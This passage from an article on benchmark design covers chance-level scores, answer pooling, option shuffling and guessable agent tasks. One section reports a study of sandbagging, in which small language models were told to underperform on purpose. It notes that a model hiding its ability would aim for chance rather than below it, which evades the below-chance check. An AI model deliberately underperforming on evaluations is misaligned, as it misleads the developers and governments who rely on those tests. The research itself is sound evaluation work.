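The expected score is below the chance level *g* only if *d*, the fraction of known answers the test-taker spoils, is greater than 1 − *g*, however much the test-taker knows. That means spoiling more than 50% of known answers on a two-option test, more than 75% with four options, and more than 90% with ten. A test-taker who wants to look moderately weak can spoil fewer and keep the expected score above chance.

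### Do language models avoid the right answer?

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test of ability *sandbagging*. It worries them because developers and governments rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the psychologists' method would detect sandbagging in three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

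Each model answered 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro in each of four subjects, once under ordinary instructions and once after being told to do badly on purpose, giving 12 combinations of model and subject. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that at least 3 of the 12 would score significantly below 10%, after a Bonferroni correction that set α at 0.01/12. With that correction, 29 or fewer correct answers (5.8%) would have been significant.

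None of the 12 came close. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama did change its behaviour:

| Subject | Llama, ordinary instructions | Llama, told to do badly | Previously correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 27.4% | 16.6% | 65.7% |
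| Law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 69.7% |
| Psychology | 57.6% | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| Economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 51.2% |

The last column is well short of the 90% that a below-chance score requires on a ten-option test. The model also doesn't seem to have identified the right answers and avoided them. When told to do badly, it shifted towards the middle options, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. Its accuracy on physics questions rose by 32.7 percentage points where E was correct and fell by 22.7 points where A was correct.

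With a more explicit instruction that specified what kind of wrong answer to give, seven of the eight subject scores for Qwen and Phi fell below 10%, with a minimum of 2.4%. Each score comes from only about 167 questions, but by the binomial formula, four of the eight would pass the strict threshold that Cacioli used for the main test. This shows that both models can avoid right answers, though the general instruction to do badly didn't make them do so. Llama stayed above 10% even with the explicit instruction.

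Cacioli suggests looking for a change in how often a model picks each letter, which would have immediately revealed sandbagging in Llama. The idea came from examining the results afterwards, so it still needs a separate test. It also requires a comparison run without sandbagging, which an evaluator may not have. Many models favour certain letters even when they aren't sandbagging, so an uneven distribution alone is weak evidence.

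The result applies to models with up to about 8 billion parameters that were openly asked to underperform. A larger model may comply by working out the right answer and choosing another, and a below-chance score could then reveal that it knew the answers. A model that hides its ability without being asked has no reason to score below chance, since a score at chance would look more natural.

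## Designing questions that are harder to guess

A benchmark's author can lower the score that guessing earns in several ways, each with its own cost. These are the chances that a random guess earns the mark for a question:

| Design | Chance of a lucky mark | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | – |
| Ten options | 10% | Six more wrong options to write and check |
| Five four-option questions sharing one list of 20 | 5% | Needs several questions on one text or topic |
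| Four options, right in four different orders | 0.4% | Four times as many runs |
| Open answer | Usually near 0% | Marking errors |

All these figures assume blind guessing. A model that can rule out some options, or that repeats its guesses, may do much better.

### Adding options

Extra options lower the critical value and make each question more informative. Suppose a model knows one answer in fifteen and guesses the rest:

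| Options | Critical value on 100 questions, α = 0.05 | Model's expected accuracy | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 53.3% | about 1,390 |
| 4 | 33 | 30% | about 480 |
| 10 | 16 | 16% | about 180 |

On a 100-question test, this model would reach the critical value 29% of the time with four options and 54% of the time with ten. For a model that knows only a small share *s* of the answers, the number of questions needed is roughly

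*n* ≈ 6.2 / (*s*² × (*k* − 1))

Going from four options to ten therefore saves up to two thirds of the questions. Saving two thirds again would take 28 options.

Extra options make a question harder to guess only if a model can't easily rule them out. If the six added options are obviously wrong, a model can eliminate them, guess among the other four and average 25%. It would then reach the ten-option critical value of 16 about 99% of the time.

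Exam writers often struggle to produce enough tempting wrong options. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 four-option questions from nursing exams in Hong Kong. They counted a wrong option as working if at least 5% of students chose it and weaker students chose it more often than stronger ones. The average question had 1.54 working wrong options. Only 13.8% of questions had three, and 12.3% had none. A student who could rule out every non-working option and guessed among the rest would average 46%. That is an upper limit, because some options were counted as non-working because they attracted stronger students.

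Five-option questions have the same problem. In *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, only 6% had four working wrong options. A weak language model might still choose an option that no student picks, so a benchmark's author should count how often weak models choose each option.

Extra options can also turn out to be correct. *WiCkeD* (2025) points out that plausible wrong options are hard to write and often need checking by hand. When Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro, their reviewers recorded 2,266 supposedly wrong options that were right.

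### Very long lists

Extra options may make little difference to a model that can work out the answer. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between five and eleven options for GPT-4o and Llama models on school mathematics problems, but Gemma scored up to 22 percentage points lower with eleven.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, went much further. Their models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 3 to 99 correct ones. The correct sentences came either from an easy set or from the full range of difficulty:

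| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full range, 4 options | Full range, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

The lower chance of a lucky guess explains only a small part of the largest drop. Under the know-or-guess model, EXAONE's score would fall from 81.2% with four options to about 75% with a hundred, but it fell to 14%. A longer list also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct sentences, it will flag at least one of three 9% of the time, and at least one of 99 will be flagged 95% of the time. Another model, HyperCLOVAX, chose one of the first ten positions about 63% of the time on the hundred-option test, although only about 10% of the correct answers were there.

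*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found similar drops when the number of options rose from 5 to 160. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt did not have the same effect, so prompt length alone was not the cause. With 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 points when the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B choose within small groups first, or combined its answers from several shuffled orders. A very long list therefore tests how well a model compares many candidates, which a benchmark's author may not want to measure.

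### Sharing one list among several questions

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make existing questions harder without writing new options. Their method, *answer pooling*, has three steps:

1. Take several questions about the same text, image, video or topic.
2. Put all their options, right and wrong, into one shuffled list.
3. Ask the model to match each question to an option, using each option at most once.

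Five four-option questions give a list of 20. A blind guesser has 20 choices for the first question, 19 for the second, and so on, so the probability of getting all five right is

1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1 / 1,860,480, or about 0.0000005

In the ordinary format, the chance of guessing all five four-option questions in a group correctly is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. With 300 such groups, a guesser has a 25% chance of getting at least one completely right, so the critical value at α = 0.05 is two groups. Pooling the answer options lowers the critical value to one group.

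But a model can often tell which options belong to which question. On QuALITY, a reading test, between 82% and 97% of models' choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% for a blind guesser. A model that recognises these four options and knows nothing else returns to a chance level of 25% per question and 0.001 per group. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages, models kept about half of their pooled accuracy, scoring roughly 30%, far above the 5% for blind guessing. An evaluator should therefore measure accuracy without the passages instead of relying on the calculated baseline.

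The researchers call the difference between ordinary and pooled accuracy the *elimination credit*. They reason that a model that recognises the right answer will pick it in either format, while a model that gets there by eliminating three bad options will struggle with 19. These are some of the results on QuALITY:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Elimination credit (points) | All five right, ordinary | All five right, pooled |
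|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 | 78.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 | 38.0% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 21.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 | 20.0% | 3.7% |

Across eight benchmarks and 18 models, every model scored lower with pooling on every benchmark it was tested on. On QuALITY, five of the models averaged 76% in the ordinary format and 60% with normal pooling, but 84% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, so the longer list alone did not cause the drop.

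Under the know-or-guess model, fewer lucky guesses explain about 8 of the 24 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost. Elimination may explain much of the rest, but pooling also adds tempting wrong answers, which can mislead a model that wasn't eliminating anything. Some of the added options may also be right, and a check by three models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this problem. The elimination credit therefore measures how much harder pooling makes the task, and elimination is only one possible reason.

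Pooling put Gemma 3 12B ahead of gpt-oss-120b, but only by two points, and regrouping the questions can change scores by up to three.

Eltahir and colleagues suggest making the groups larger as models improve. When they went from three questions per group to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got completely right fell from 35% to 9%. Most of that drop comes from requiring six right answers instead of three, since the share would have fallen to about 11% even if accuracy had stayed at 69.5% per question.

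The method needs benchmarks with several questions per text or topic. Medical exams already use a similar format, called extended matching questions. According to *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, all the questions on a theme share one list of 5 to more than 25 options.

### Asking again with altered options

Another approach is to ask each question several times and give credit only if the model is right every time, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* proposes. Its figure of one in ten million for ten lucky answers holds only for independent guesses. The real chance depends on how the model guesses and whether the evaluator shuffles the options:

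| How the model guesses | Same order every time | Shuffled every time |
|---|---|---|
| A new random choice each time | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Always the same letter | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Always the same option, wherever it appears | 20% | 20% |

Shuffling fixes the problem of a favourite letter, but not of a favourite option, such as the longest one.

The study also changes the options. It turns each five-option question into 26 versions, ten with five options, eight with three and eight with two. Some include "none of the above". Removing options doesn't expose a model with a fixed ranking of the options either, because the option it ranks above the four others still ranks first when some of them are removed. If it never chose "none of the above", such a model would get all 26 versions right on a fifth of the questions by chance.

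Real models seem to change many of their guesses when the answer order changes. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* gave credit only for questions that a model got right both before and after shuffling. Llama 3 70B Instruct's score fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B's fell from 51.7% to 38.0%. The know-or-guess model predicts scores of 75.4% and 39.6% if these models guess anew after each shuffle, and no drop if they stick to the same option.

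The 26 versions had a large effect on scores on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right on all 26 versions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 32% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% | 42% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% | 28% |

The adjusted score is the study's proposed replacement for accuracy:

adjusted score = accuracy × (1 − (accuracy − share right on all versions))

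This score does little to remove luck. A blind guesser with 20% accuracy that gets almost no question right on all versions would still score 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The share of questions answered correctly on all versions removes luck better, but it heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 26 right only about 26% of the time.

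Averaging over all the versions is also misleading, because those with two or three options raise the average guessing rate from 20% to 33%. BioMistral averaged 58% over all 26 versions, but 43% over the ten with five options.

### Open answers

Without options, a guesser usually has almost no chance, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right. Suppose the marker accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of correct ones. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

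*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If a marker accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *r* of right ones, a model that is never right scores *f*, so *f* takes the place of the guessing rate. If *f* is 2% and *r* is 10%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 54.8%. An evaluator can estimate *f* by giving the marker a batch of answers known to be wrong.

Some open questions are easy to guess anyway. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for these in benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of agents at work and score how guessable each task was:

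| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Guessing is practically impossible |
| 1 | Guessing is possible but rarely works (for example, less than 10% of the time) |
| 2 | Guessing works often enough to matter (for example, at least 10% of the time) |
| 3 | As for 2, and the model clearly guessed its way to the answer |

By this standard, any multiple-choice question with ten or fewer options scores at least 2.

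The clearest problems were in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. Many of the answers are labels, axes or colours from a small set, and some models guessed "<0.05" for a p-value without finishing the task. CORE-Bench also marked some correct answers wrong because it required an exact match. For example, it rejected "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour when the expected answer was "blue". Some tasks also lacked instructions on how many decimal places to give.

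Human reviewers checked 79 of the 256 records that the models had scored for guessability. Mohl and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the guessable tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 44%. These estimates are based on only 19 confirmed cases, and the reviewers could see the models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

A clean audit is convincing only if it covers enough records. To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of them with 95% confidence, an auditor who finds none needs *n* records such that

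(1 − 0.05 × *d*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

where *d* is the share of flaws that the auditor would catch. That takes 59 records if the auditor catches everything, and 119 if the auditor catches half.

When a task has no simple formula for the score from guessing, an author can also run a random player. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive psychology experiments, used a script that pressed random valid keys. The script passed several of the benchmark's checks too easily, so *CogArena* tightened, replaced or dropped them. In 100 sessions with the revised checks, the script passed each one less than half the time.
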